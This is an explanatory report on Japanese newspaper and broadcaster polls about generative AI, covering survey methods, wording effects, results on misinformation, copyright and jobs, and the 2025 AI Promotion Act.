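# Japanese media opinion polls on generative AI and its regulation, 2023 to 2025

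## How Japanese opinion polls are made, and how Japan governed AI before 2025

Since April 2023, Japanese newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies have asked about generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content on request) in their national opinion polls. The questions have covered false information, copyright, jobs and regulation. The answers show what people in Japan thought while the government was deciding whether voluntary guidelines were enough or the country needed a law. Parliament passed one, the AI Promotion Act, in 2025.

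### The pollsters and their methods

Seven organisations matter most in this report. NHK is the public broadcaster. The Yomiuri, the Asahi and the Mainichi are national daily newspapers, and the Nikkei is the main business daily. Kyodo and Jiji are news agencies, which supply stories to other outlets.

Most of them poll by random digit dialling, in which a computer generates landline and mobile numbers at random and operators call them. Miki Masaki of NHK described the procedure in 明るい選挙推進協会's *考える主権者をめざす情報誌* (2021), a magazine on elections and voting. On a landline, the operator first asks how many voters live in the household and then picks one at random, because otherwise the sample would over-represent the people who usually answer the phone. NHK collects about 1,200 replies a month this way. The method is fast and costs much less than interviews, which suits a newsroom that wants reactions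 to a new cabinet or a contested law. But respondents only hear the questions, so a poll has room for only about ten simple ones, which is a limitation for subjects that need some explaining, such as AI regulation.

Media outlets began adding mobile numbers to their landline samples in 2016 (Hosogai 2019, *Current State of RDD Surveys and Challenges Ahead*). The change reached more young people, but men were overrepresented in the mobile sample. The Asahi began calling mobiles that year (齋藤, *Google Surveysと有権者名簿抽出ネット調査*). 福田 tested the combination for the Yomiuri's monthly poll and judged the data good enough to use (2017, *固定電話と携帯電話を対象とした電話調査の導入と推定値の評価*). Nikkei and Kyodo also call both kinds of number.

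The Mainichi adopted a different method in April 2020. Mobile users who agree to an automated call receive a text message with a link to a web questionnaire, while landline users answer a recorded voice. The company that runs its polls has since developed a smartphone poll, the "d-survey", as a successor to random digit dialling. It can select only people in its pool, which 平田, in *ポストＲＤＤの新機軸「ｄサーベイ」*, put at about 65 million in September 2023, a little over 60% of Japanese voters.

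Jiji still sends interviewers to people's homes. In May 2025 it approached 2,000 adults and 1,175 (58.8%) replied, according to 中央調査社's *第17回「メディアに関する全国世論調査」（2024年）結果の概要* (2025). Japanese researchers long treated face-to-face interviews as the standard for polling because the interviewer can clear up misunderstandings and knows who is answering. But these interviews are slow and expensive, and fewer people now take part. Masaki notes that the response rate for NHK's long-running interview survey of Japanese attitudes fell from nearly 80% in the 1970s to 50.9% in 2018. Drop-off surveys are a variant in which the interviewer leaves a questionnaire and returns to collect it.

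In a mail survey, the pollster sends questionnaires to people drawn at random, usually from electoral rolls. Respondents can read long questions and answer when it suits them. But fieldwork takes weeks, and a big news event during that time can shift the answers. NHK turned to this method during the pandemic, and its mail surveys in 2020 all had response rates above 60%. NHK's research institute has also tried offering a web form first and using the post alongside it. *無作為抽出によるWEB・郵送ミックスモード実験調査の結果の概要* (荒牧, 福田 and 萩原, 2025) describes a trial with a random sample in February and March 2023. *The Asahi Shimbun’s Election Research Methodology* (Saito, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the Asahi now combines telephone and online answers for election polls.

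All of these methods start from a random sample, and NHK reserves the Japanese word for an opinion poll, *yoron chōsa*, for surveys that do. A reader survey instead covers a newspaper's own subscribers or registered users, so its results can't be reliably applied to everyone else. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to answer web surveys, often for a small reward. Research companies can match a panel sample to the population by age and sex, but its members still chose to join. 大森 (2021), in *インターネット調査のサンプル特性*, put the same questions to an online sample and a random face-to-face sample and compared both with the census. The online respondents were more likely to live in big cities and had more education, and some answered with as little effort as possible. The face-to-face sample was also biased, with too many homeowners, so a random sample is not automatically a reliable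 benchmark for correcting a panel.

### One mail survey, step by step

In late 2023 the Mainichi and Saitama University ran their annual mail survey on current affairs. *毎日新聞社・埼玉大学社会調査研究センター 共同時事世論調査「日本の世論 2023」* (松本, 2024) contains the whole questionnaire and the results, so readers can follow the procedure closely.

1. The researchers sorted the country's districts into groups and chose 240 sites at random from within them.
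2. At those sites, with the approval of the local election commissions, they drew 2,400 people at random from the electoral rolls, an average of ten per site.
3. In mid-October they posted the questionnaire, with 33 numbered questions on current affairs and a dozen about the respondent. Only the person named on the envelope was to answer, by 2 November, either on paper or through a smartphone form.
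4. They offered each respondent a 500-yen book token, or a donation of the same amount to one of three charities. Almost exactly half chose to donate.
5. By early December they had 1,265 valid replies, 923 by post and 342 online. That is a response rate of about 53%.

AI came up once, as one of several remedies for Japan's shortage of workers. Respondents could choose more than one, and 58% chose using AI and other new technology to save labour, ahead of having older people work more (47%) and bringing in more foreign workers (28%). The option mentioned no drawbacks or risks, so the figure is weak evidence of what people thought about AI in general.

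How precise is a result from 1,265 people? The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone is likely to move a percentage, by convention in 95 of 100 samples. For a share *p* and *n* replies the formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an answer of 50% this gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,265) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 percentage points either way. If half the respondents agree with something, the figure for all voters probably lies between 47% and 53%, provided that sampling is the only source of error. The margin is widest at 50%. It also grows quickly in small groups: the Cabinet Office's table of margins, in *本報告書を読む際の注意*, gives 3.1 points for 1,000 replies and 9.8 points for 100. About 100 of the Mainichi's respondents were under 30, so a figure for young people alone is very rough. Comparing two polls adds their errors together. With 1,000 replies in each and answers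 near 50%, a change of less than about 4.4 points could be chance.

The formula assumes that the researchers drew each person independently from the whole country, but they drew people in clusters. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so this widens the margin of error. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of replies per site and *ρ* measures how alike people at one site are. The survey had about 5.3 replies per site. Assuming *ρ* is 0.05, the margin would rise from 2.8 to about 3.0 points. Sorting the districts into groups beforehand narrows the margin, and the Cabinet Office notes that the combined design can slightly raise or lower the error.

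Non-response is a bigger worry, since the formula leaves it out. Suppose that 50% of those who replied favoured a new AI law, but only 40% of those who did not reply would have. The true figure would then be about 45%, well outside the margin of error. Masao Matsumoto of Saitama University wrote in 明るい選挙推進協会's magazine that random sampling can make the people selected a miniature of the electorate, but not the people who answer.

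### Mode effects and wording effects

A mode effect is a difference in results caused by how pollsters sampled and questioned people. The Cabinet Office, which runs the government's own polls, measured one in November and December 2023 by asking two random samples the same questions about daily life. According to *調査の概要*, the methods chapter of its report, the office mailed questionnaires to 5,000 people and sent interviewers to 3,000 others. The response rates were similar, at 61.5% by mail and 57.1% face to face.

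The answers differed between the mail and face-to-face surveys. *比較結果の概要* reports that 49.0% of mail respondents were satisfied with their lives, compared with 66.7% of those interviewed face to face. The share who felt worse off than a year earlier was 35.9% by mail and 25.0% in interviews. Sampling error could account for only about 3 points of the 17.7-point gap in satisfaction. Age does not explain the gap either, because it was at least 15.9 points in every age group. The most likely reason is the interviewer's presence. Matsumoto argues that people who fill in a form alone can drop the polite front they would keep up in conversation.

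前田 (2005), in *郵送調査法の特徴に関する一研究*, found that people choose middle options such as "cannot say either way" far more often in mail surveys than in interviews, and that rewording the question hardly changes this. A mail survey can therefore make the public look more undecided about AI than an interview survey taken in the same month.

Differences in response rates by age are a particular problem for polls on AI. In the Cabinet Office's mail sample, 45.2% of people in their twenties replied, compared with 73.7% of those in their sixties, and the gap was wider in the interviews. 中央調査社 reports that younger people use generative AI more, so a poll that misses many of them will tend to understate its use unless the pollster corrects for age.

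A wording effect is a difference in poll results caused by the phrasing of a question and its answer options. In an invented example, one pollster asks, "Should the government strengthen the regulation of generative AI?", and 70% say yes. Another asks, "Should the government strengthen the regulation of generative AI even if this slows innovation, or keep rules light so that companies can move faster?", and 50% choose regulation. This gap could appear without anyone changing their mind, because only the second question mentions a drawback of regulation.

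Japanese pollsters have used the second kind of question. In July and August 2024 the Japan Press Research Institute, a foundation that studies the news media, ran a drop-off survey of 5,000 adults drawn from resident registers, and 2,906 replied. One statement held that the government should keep regulation to a minimum so that Japan does not fall behind in AI, even if there is harm such as fake news and copyright infringement. The opposing statement held that the government should strengthen regulation to remove such harm, even if Japan does fall behind. 中央調査社, which carried out the fieldwork, reports that 59.7% leaned towards stronger regulation and 19.1% towards minimal regulation. Most respondents therefore favoured stronger regulation even when the question mentioned that Japan might fall behind. But both statements also mentioned fake news and copyright infringement, which may have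 increased support for regulation. Without a plain version of the question for comparison, we cannot tell how much either part of the wording affected the result.

What comes before a question also affects the answers. Shigeru Tamura of the University of Nagano expects a question asking if Japan has too many civil servants to get very different answers depending on whether the pollster first mentions recent scandals or overworked public health centres. A question on AI rules that follows several on deepfakes has the same weakness.

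### Japan's approach to AI before 2025

When the first of these polls appeared, Japan had no general law on AI. It relied on existing statutes and on soft law, meaning guidelines that the government expects companies to follow but that carry no legal penalty.

The government set up an AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) in May 2023, with eight members from universities, business and the legal profession and the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo as chair. On 26 May, days after the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the council published an interim discussion paper, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). It started from the principle that AI developers and service providers should comply with existing laws and guidelines. The government should consider further measures only where those fell short, and should avoid excessive regulation. The council also declined to treat binding law and soft law as an either/or choice.

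The council listed seven areas of risk: leaks of confidential or personal information, more sophisticated crime, false information that destabilises society, cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement, and unemployment. Its remedies were mostly modest. It pointed to existing offences such as defamation and obstruction of business to deal with false information, and encouraged research on software that detects AI-made content. To deal with unemployment, it recommended gathering evidence and retraining workers. The council also warned that not using AI could leave Japan's productivity behind that of other countries and increase its deficit in digital services, which was already 4 trillion yen by some estimates. The 2024 trade-off question asked the public to weigh much the same considerations.

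The council also called for a review of the government's existing AI guidelines. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries replaced them with a single set, the AI Guidelines for Business. These voluntary guidelines set out principles such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency for companies that develop AI, provide services built on it or use it in their work.

On copyright, by contrast, Japan already had a permissive law. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work without permission for purposes other than enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses. Data analysis is one such purpose, so in principle a company may train an AI model on books, pictures or news articles without asking the people who made them, even for profit. The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, and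 the council asked the government to clarify when training would cause such harm. The exception covers only training, so someone who uses AI to produce a picture that closely resembles an existing one, and that draws on it, can still infringe copyright.

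## The first polls on ChatGPT, false information and jobs, 2023 and 2024

### Spring 2023: ChatGPT and the first questions on regulation

The Nikkei surveyed its readers online from 3 to 6 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2,099 respondents were registered Nikkei users aged 20 or over, all in work. Nikkei Research, the newspaper's research company, reported in *Asking Nikkei Readers* that 20% already used generative AI at work. Its shorter summary, *Nikkei Reader Survey on Generative AI*, gives the figure as 18% and adds that 74% were very or somewhat interested in the technology.

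Those who already used generative AI mostly used it for supporting tasks, with 57% using it for research, 51% for gathering ideas, 48% for writing texts and 16% for help with programming. Many found it good enough for such work but too inaccurate to rely on entirely. Three quarters of respondents agreed that the spread of generative AI would help their work, including 25% who agreed strongly. The shorter summary instead gives 64% for "useful", the same figure it gives for the top concern, the accuracy and fairness of information. Either the two pages report different questions or one of the numbers is wrong.

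The respondents were readers of a business newspaper, who are not typical of the country. More than a year later, in summer 2024, only 7.2% of the Japan Press Research Institute's random sample of adults used generative AI for work, according to 中央調査社. That sample included retired people, which explains part of the gap between the two surveys.

Kyodo asked the general public a question about AI in a telephone poll that began on 29 April 2023. According to The Japan Times, Kyodo called 510 landline households with eligible voters and got answers from 426 (84%). It also called 2,461 mobile numbers and got 620 answers (25%), so mobile users made up 59% of the 1,046 respondents.

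In that poll, 69.4% wanted stricter regulation of the development of AI. The margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, but the wording is a bigger source of doubt, because The Japan Times gives neither the exact question nor the other answer options. Eigo-Net's *70% of Japanese want rules for AI chatbots* (2023), a short news item for people learning English, describes the same result as support for stricter regulation of AI chatbots. The difference matters because someone could want tighter rules for chatbots that collect personal data and have no opinion about AI that reads medical scans. "Stricter" is also vague because Japan had no general AI law for respondents to use as a baseline.

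On 17 May 2023 the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association, whose members include the Yomiuri and the other big dailies, published its *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023). The association objected to the unauthorised use of copyrighted works by AI, and argued that laws had not caught up with the technology and that AI developers disclosed too little. Because AI companies can use their articles for training, newspapers have a commercial interest in the results of their copyright polls. Random sampling prevents that interest from influencing who is polled, but not how the questions are worded.

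Later that month, after the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the Yomiuri found that 86% of respondents favoured legal or other limits on AI. These limits could include voluntary guidelines as well as laws, and could apply to the companies that build AI systems or to the people who use them. Without the exact question and the number of replies, the figure is only a rough sign that most people wanted some kind of control.

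### Fake videos of the prime minister, November 2023

In autumn 2023, AI-generated fake videos of politicians, including Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and former prime minister Yoshihide Suga, appeared on social media. The Yomiuri asked about such videos in its national poll of 17 to 19 November. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% thought the government needed to take measures against harmful AI-generated fake videos, and 17% thought it did not. The article does not give the sample size or method, though the Yomiuri conducts its regular monthly poll by telephone.

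Men and women gave almost the same answers (75% and 74%), but age made a difference:

| Age | Wanted government measures against fake videos |
|---|---|
| 18–39 | 66% |
| 40–59 | 81% |
| 60 and over | 75% |

The 15-point gap between the youngest and middle age groups is very probably real if the poll had 1,000 replies, with 200 from the youngest group, 300 from the middle one and 500 from the oldest. The margin of error on that difference would then be about 8 points. The 6-point gap between the two older groups would be on the borderline of statistical significance. Younger people tend to be more optimistic about generative AI, which may be why fewer of them wanted measures, but the pollsters did not ask for reasons.

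The question was easy to agree with because "measures" could mean a new law, a public warning or research on detection software. The government's AI Strategy Council had already recommended such research in May, so respondents content with the government's plans could still answer yes. The word "harmful" also made it awkward to say no.

In the same poll, 80% agreed that it was necessary to regulate AI's use of copyrighted material, through legislation or other means, to prevent unauthorised use, and 14% disagreed. The Yomiuri Shimbun told its readers that current law generally allows AI to learn from such works without permission, but it is unclear whether the interviewers told respondents this. If they did not, some people may have thought they were supporting the enforcement of an existing rule rather than a new one.

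### The Yomiuri's mail survey of spring 2024

The Yomiuri Shimbun asked about AI again in a national mail survey in March and April 2024, this time with a series of questions. Its article *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan* (2024) gives the main results but no sample size or response rate.

The survey found that 89% thought the government needed to regulate AI-generated misinformation by law. This is a stronger proposal than the "measures" of November because it rules out voluntary guidelines. The survey also found that 86% feared such misinformation could manipulate public opinion now that it is easier to create. That question combined a fear with a reason for it, so someone who agreed only with the reason may have accepted the fear as well.

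The survey also asked how much misinformation would influence the way people vote. Again, 89% expected an influence, but only 28% expected a great influence, while 61% expected some.

A few months later, the Japan Press Research Institute asked adults whether they were confident that AI-made fake news would not fool them, and 87.9% said they were not, according to 中央調査社. Half of this group had no confidence at all, and the other half were more doubtful than confident. Only 1.5% of all respondents were fully confident.

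Three of the Yomiuri's questions let respondents choose as many answers as they liked:

| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Concerns about the use and spread of generative AI | Criminal misuse 65%; unintended spread of false information 63%; spread of false information 60%; weaker ability to think and judge 50% |
| Hoped-for benefits | More efficient work 53%; help with labour shortages 45%; lower costs 35%; fewer human errors 35% |
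| Fields that should not use generative AI | News reporting 36%; elections 33%; security and defence 33%; the judiciary 31%; child-rearing 31%; culture and arts 31% |

The second and third concerns look almost identical in English, but "unintended" probably refers to people who pass on a falsehood without realising it. Respondents were generally readier to name dangers than benefits. Three concerns reached 60%, while only one benefit passed 50%.

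The 45% in the Yomiuri's poll who hoped AI would help with labour shortages is compatible with the 58% in the Mainichi's mail survey who chose new technology as a remedy, because the two papers framed the question differently. In the questionnaire that 松本 published, the Mainichi began with the shortage and asked what to do about it, while the Yomiuri began with AI and asked what good might come of it.

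Nearly nine in ten respondents wanted a law against AI-made misinformation, but no more than 36% chose any one field when asked where generative AI should not be used. This suggests that people objected to particular harms more than to the technology itself. However, the question format exaggerates the contrast, because people usually tick fewer items on a list than they would agree with if asked about each one separately.

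News reporting topped that list in a survey run by a newspaper, which might have influenced the answers. The Japan Press Research Institute, which also has ties to the news industry, found resistance to AI in journalism too, using a random sample and different questions. In its survey, 56.7% thought an increase in AI-written news articles would be bad, 15.5% thought it would be good and 27.4% did not know. The most common worries were that fake news would slip in without human judgement (48.9%) and that it would become unclear who was responsible for an article (44.5%).

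The Yomiuri found that 82% of respondents wanted to revise the law to prevent unauthorised use of copyrighted works. This is close to the 80% in November, but the two results are not strictly comparable. The November question also accepted "other means", while the later one specified a change in the law, and the Yomiuri had switched from its regular poll to a mail survey.

### Why the figures on regulation are not a trend

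The best-known results seem to show demand for regulation rising from 69% in April 2023 to 89% a year later. The table lists what each question proposed.

| Date | Poll | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Kyodo, telephone, 1,046 replies | Stricter regulation of AI development | 69.4% |
| May 2023 | Yomiuri | Legal or other limits on AI | 86% |
| November 2023 | Yomiuri, sample size not stated | Government measures against harmful AI-generated fake videos | 75% |
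| November 2023 | The same poll | Rules on AI's use of copyrighted material, by law or other means | 80% |
| March–April 2024 | Yomiuri, mail, sample size not stated | Legal regulation of AI-generated misinformation | 89% |
| March–April 2024 | The same survey | Revision of copyright law | 82% |
| July–August 2024 | Japan Press Research Institute, drop-off, 2,906 replies | Stronger regulation, even if Japan falls behind in AI | 59.7% |

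Differences between the questions explain these figures much more simply than changes in opinion do. If the figures showed a trend, support would have risen by about 17 points within a month, fallen by 11 by November, risen by 14 by the spring and fallen by almost 30 over the summer. Opinion rarely moves like that without a dramatic event.

The two Yomiuri polls that asked about both false information and copyright support this reading. In November 2023, 75% of respondents supported action on fake videos and 80% supported rules on copyright. In spring 2024 the order was reversed, with 89% supporting a law on misinformation and 82% a new copyright law. Changing what was to be regulated changed support by 5 to 7 points, and neither timing nor sampling method can explain these gaps because each is between answers in the same poll.

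Undecided respondents also make the polls harder to compare. In November, 8% took neither side on fake videos. Excluding them, support was 82%, much closer to the later 89%. Kyodo's 69.4% may also look low because many people were undecided, but The Japan Times does not report how many opposed stricter regulation and how many had no opinion.

Most of the questions also name a harm, such as misinformation, harmful videos or unauthorised use. Few people want to defend these things, and none of the Yomiuri's proposals in the table mentions a drawback. Kyodo's question was about AI development in general and drew less support than any of the Yomiuri's. The press institute's question did mention a drawback and drew the least support of all, but it also differed in that respondents chose between two opposing statements. The Yomiuri's 86% in May 2023 does not quite fit this pattern, because that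 question was also about AI in general.

Every version of the question found a majority for more control, from about six in ten people when it mentioned falling behind other countries to about nine in ten when it concerned misinformation alone. To measure a trend, a pollster would have to repeat one question with the same wording and method.

### Jobs

Questions about jobs were just as sensitive to wording. In March 2023, a month before the first media polls on ChatGPT, the policy think tank NIRA asked an online panel about "digitalisation and technological innovation", without mentioning AI by name. NIRA matched 2,000 panel members to the census by sex, age and region, and included a trap question that told people which answer to pick, to catch those who were not reading. That left 1,805 valid replies, which Atsushi Inoue (2023) weighted in *技術革新と政策需要との関連性* by factors including employment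 and voting in the 2022 upper house election.

Inoue found that 46% thought it likely that they or a family member would lose their job to technology, while 30% thought it likely that technology would create new work they would like to try. The two beliefs overlap:

| | Expects no appealing new work | Expects appealing new work |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not expect job loss** | 37% | 17% |
| **Expects job loss** | 33% | 13% |

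So the largest group expected neither. Inoue calls the 46% "anxiety about technological unemployment", but the question was about what was likely to happen, and a person can expect a job to disappear without being anxious about it. Asking about "you or your family" also produces a higher figure than asking about the respondent's job alone.

People who expected job losses were more likely to favour income redistribution and wider public services. They were also more likely to hold populist attitudes, such as wanting a leader who represents the people more directly than the existing parties do. Those who expected appealing new work spent more time studying, were more open to changing jobs and distrusted the government less. These correlations do not show that fear of technology changes anyone's politics. Both groups were more willing than others to pay extra taxes or contributions for employment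 support such as training, but only 9% of the whole sample were willing.

Inoue suspects that the media encourage the pessimistic view. A rough search of the Nikkei newspaper from January 2010 to August 2023 found 88 articles that combined "artificial intelligence" with phrases for taking jobs, and only 4 with phrases for creating them.

The Japan Press Research Institute asked about AI directly in summer 2024. 中央調査社 reports that 49.1% expected AI to replace at least part of their own job, with 42.4% expecting it to replace part of the job and only 6.6% much of it. Another 28.5% expected almost no replacement, and 22.0% did not know. Clerical workers (69.3%) and managers (68.0%) were more likely than researchers and engineers (61.5%) to expect AI to take over at least part of their jobs.

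Nomura Research Institute, a consulting firm, got a lower figure at almost the same time. In August 2024 it left questionnaires at the homes of 10,000 people aged 15 to 79, and 30% associated generative AI with taking people's jobs (小岩井, 2025, *生成AI若者の見方は多様 人の仕事奪うと見る10代48％*). The statement was about human work in general, so it does not measure how many people feared for their own jobs. Both surveys used questionnaires left at people's homes, so sampling explains little of the gap between 30% and 49.1%.

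The size of Nomura's survey makes it useful for studying the young, whom most polls reach in very small numbers. Teenagers, here meaning people aged 15 to 19, were both more hopeful and more worried than the average respondent:

- 48% thought that generative AI takes people's jobs, compared with 34% of people in their twenties and 30% overall.
- 37% found it vaguely frightening, the highest share of any age group, though the overall figure was close behind at 34%.
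- 49% thought that it enriches people's lives, just ahead of people in their twenties (47%) and thirties (44%).
- 37% thought that it makes for a better society, compared with 30% of people in their twenties and 27% of those in their thirties.

People in their thirties were the most likely to think that generative AI improves efficiency and productivity, at 64%, compared with 56% of teenagers. Nomura suggests that people in their thirties have a specific benefit in mind, while young people think of more abstract ones. Teenagers give more weight to the effect on jobs, perhaps because most of their working lives are ahead of them.

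Experience may play a part as well. Nomura found that 20% of teenagers and 21% of people in their twenties had used generative AI, compared with 3% of those in their sixties and 1% of those in their seventies. Overall, 9% had used it and 40% had not heard of it. The Nippon Foundation's *One Third of Japanese Youths Have Used Generative AI* (2023) reported a much higher usage rate of 36.1% from an online poll of 1,000 people aged 17 to 19 in August 2023, a year before Nomura's. Use among teenagers is very unlikely to have fallen by almost half in a year when the technology was spreading. The foundation's respondents were slightly older on average, and people who answer polls online are probably more inclined to try new software.

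The press institute's survey also found young people more optimistic. Overall, 44.2% of adults thought the spread of generative AI would make society better and 54.2% thought it would not. The optimistic share fell steadily with age, from 63.7% among people in their twenties to 28.0% among those aged 70 or over. It was 81.1% among those aged 18 and 19, but that group had only 37 respondents, so the margin of error is about 13 points.

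Compared with people who had never used generative AI, users were also more likely to expect it to replace their jobs, yet more likely to favour minimal regulation. Users were younger, however, and the published results do not separate the effect of using AI from that of age.

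## Polls around the 2025 AI Promotion Act, and what followed

By summer 2024, every poll that asked about regulating AI had found a majority in favor of more control. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act the following spring, but the law's main purpose was to get Japan to develop and use more AI.

### What the AI Promotion Act does and leaves out

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025). The upper house passed it on 28 May and most of it came into force on 4 June, with the rest following by September. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) it runs to only 28 articles. The official outline of the Act lists its main provisions:

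- The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategy Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member.
- The government adopts a basic plan for AI research, development and use.
- The government writes guidelines in line with international norms, studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.
- Companies must cooperate with government measures.
- A review clause commits the government to change the system if necessary.

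The Act sets no fines for companies that fail to cooperate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this as the government's deliberate choice to encourage investment and experiments. The Act also leaves copyright to other ministries and the misuse of AI mostly to existing law.

### How the government used opinion data

The government said it proposed the bill because Japan was behind in AI and many people were worried about it. To show that Japan was behind, the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill cited the communications ministry's survey finding that only 9% of individuals used generative AI. To show that people were worried, it cited a 2023 study by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that current rules and laws made AI safe to use and 77% thought that AI needed regulation.

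The same KPMG figures appear in *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report that the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI law published on 4 February 2025. KPMG surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Japan's 13% was the lowest figure, but its 77% was in the middle of the range. The bill outline compared Japan with only three other countries, all below 77%, which made Japanese demand for regulation look unusually strong.

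The interim report also cited a survey of 4,000 people, who could choose several things they wanted from the government. The most common choice, at 66%, was stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI-related crime. This is a more specific demand than "regulation", and someone who wants tougher penalties for fraudsters may not want new duties for companies that build AI.

The study group recommended few such duties. It argued that penalties make rules easier to enforce but can hold back a new field, and that lawmakers need time to define exactly what they are regulating. Guidelines are easier to update but depend on companies' goodwill. The group thought Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new regulation might make them hesitate to develop useful services. It therefore wanted legal regulation only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. But it wanted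 a law to give the new headquarters clear authority and to let the government ask companies, including foreign ones, for information.

Many people who commented on the draft disagreed. The secretariat's summary of the public comments (2025) counts 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals. Individuals' main demands included regulation with penalties and compulsory disclosure of training data, while companies and industry groups warned against heavy reporting duties. JEITA, an electronics industry association, also objected to the argument about Japanese compliance, because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. The study group did not add penalties in response to the calls for them, but it did add that government guidelines should consider ways to reduce harmful output and make training data more transparent.

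These comments came from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they do not measure public opinion. The headline results that the Yomiuri, NHK and Jiji released in 2025 and 2026, discussed below, do not include a question about the Act itself, though another outlet may have asked one. Without such a poll, the best evidence on whether the Act matched what people wanted comes from questions about forms of regulation.

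### Laws or guidelines?

小川 (2024) asked those questions in detail for a University of Tokyo working paper, *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, which combined interviews at 13 companies, group interviews with 12 members of the public and an online panel survey. The survey covered 1,000 people aged 20 to 69, matched to the census by sex, age and region, and excluded anyone who said they did not know about AI. The chapter on the survey gives no fieldwork date. NEC, an electronics company, supported the research.

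One question in the Tokyo survey asked whether the government or industry bodies should step in and regulate AI firmly, or whether companies should use their own judgement so that the technology can develop. Respondents favoured firm regulation by 55% to 12%, with 33% in between. The 55% is close to the 59.7% who leaned towards stronger regulation in the Japan Press Research Institute's survey, but the Tokyo question also allowed for regulation by industry.

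The survey then described AI systems for detecting cancer, predicting reoffending, screening job applicants and assessing loans. Each respondent considered two of them and chose how strictly to enforce 16 possible requirements, such as telling people that AI is in use, explaining mistakes and checking accuracy. 小川 reports approximate shares because the answers varied little from one system or requirement to another:

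| Preferred form of control | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Law, with sanctions for violations | 20–30% |
| Government guidelines | About 40% |
| Industry guidelines | About 20% |
| Each company's own rules | 10% or less |
| No particular regulation | 10% or less |

So about 60% chose some form of guidelines, and at most 30% chose a law with sanctions. In the Yomiuri's 2024 mail survey, by contrast, 89% wanted a law against AI-generated misinformation. That survey asked about a different subject and offered different options. Many people who say yes to a law may be equally content with official guidelines if a pollster offers them. The AI Promotion Act, which provides for guidelines and has no fines, is therefore closer to public preferences than the Yomiuri's figure suggests. It still lacks the sanctions that 20–30% wanted.

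小川 also concludes that both companies and the public broadly accept a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. The evidence is stronger for companies, since interviewees at seven of the 13 explicitly supported it. For the public, 小川 relies mainly on the reasons people gave for wanting rules. About 40% chose the serious consequences of a wrong decision by AI, and about as many said that companies would not behave properly without rules. These answers show that people care about risk, but not that they want different rules for different systems. If they did, their answers should have varied between systems, but the survey was a poor test of this because all four examples were high-stakes. It included no low-risk system, such as one that recommends films, for comparison.

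小川 goes further than the government did. The paper praises the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business but recommends legislation where duties can be stated clearly, such as a ban on malicious uses of AI or a requirement to keep records so that others can investigate a failure.

### The argument over risks

In October 2025, after the government had outlined its first basic plan under the Act, the Yomiuri published an editorial, *Aren’t AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025). The newspaper argued that the government could not win public understanding for AI while downplaying its risks, and called for discussion of firm legal regulation. It cited fake celebrity advertisements that had cheated elderly people out of large sums, and sexual images made from photographs of children. It said the plan's outline acknowledged that many people were uneasy but offered too few concrete measures.

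The editorial was less convincing when it suggested that the 2018 revision of the Copyright Act might be a major cause of these harms. The revision lets developers train AI on copyrighted works but does not permit fraud, and tightening it would do little about a scam advertisement made with a foreign AI system. The complaint about the lack of concrete measures is stronger, because the AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate and advise but not impose fines.

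The government argued that using too little AI also harms Japan. According to Cabinet Office minutes from February 2025, the digital minister told the council that Japan should minimise risks, maximise benefits and become the world's most "AI-friendly" country. The minister also said that some problems could no longer be solved without digital technology. Slides by the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi (2025), listed benefits such as relieving labour shortages, detecting diseases early and predicting disasters, and risks including crime, false information, job losses and copyright infringement.

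Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) reported on the draft plan that December. The government wanted to raise individual use of generative AI from around 25% to 50% and eventually to 80%, and to attract 1 trillion yen in private investment. It also promised to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute and investigate misuse, though critics found the measures against misuse vague.

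A 2026 review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo helps explain why the government expected voluntary rules to work. According to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026), Wang and Yokoyama point out that Japanese ministries have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, and that companies worry about their reputations. But they warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, very harmful events.

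### Benefits and unease in NHK's survey

In November 2025, NHK's research institute published a broader survey of attitudes, part of an international programme that asks the same questions in many countries. The abstract of Kobayashi and Murata (2025), *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization*, gives rounded results but no fieldwork date or sample size.

Nearly 60% agreed that AI has many benefits for human life. Nearly 60% expected it to be useful in disaster prevention, about half in nursing care, and about half in healthcare. But nearly half worried about machines and AI taking people's jobs, and 70% were uncomfortable about not being able to check the accuracy of AI-generated information.

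These answers are compatible, since someone can welcome earthquake warnings from AI and still distrust a chatbot's account of the news. They also suggest that AI's reliability bothers more people than its effect on jobs, although the two questions used different words ("uncomfortable" and "worried"). The survey measured worry about jobs more directly than Inoue's 2023 survey, which covered only how likely respondents thought job losses were.

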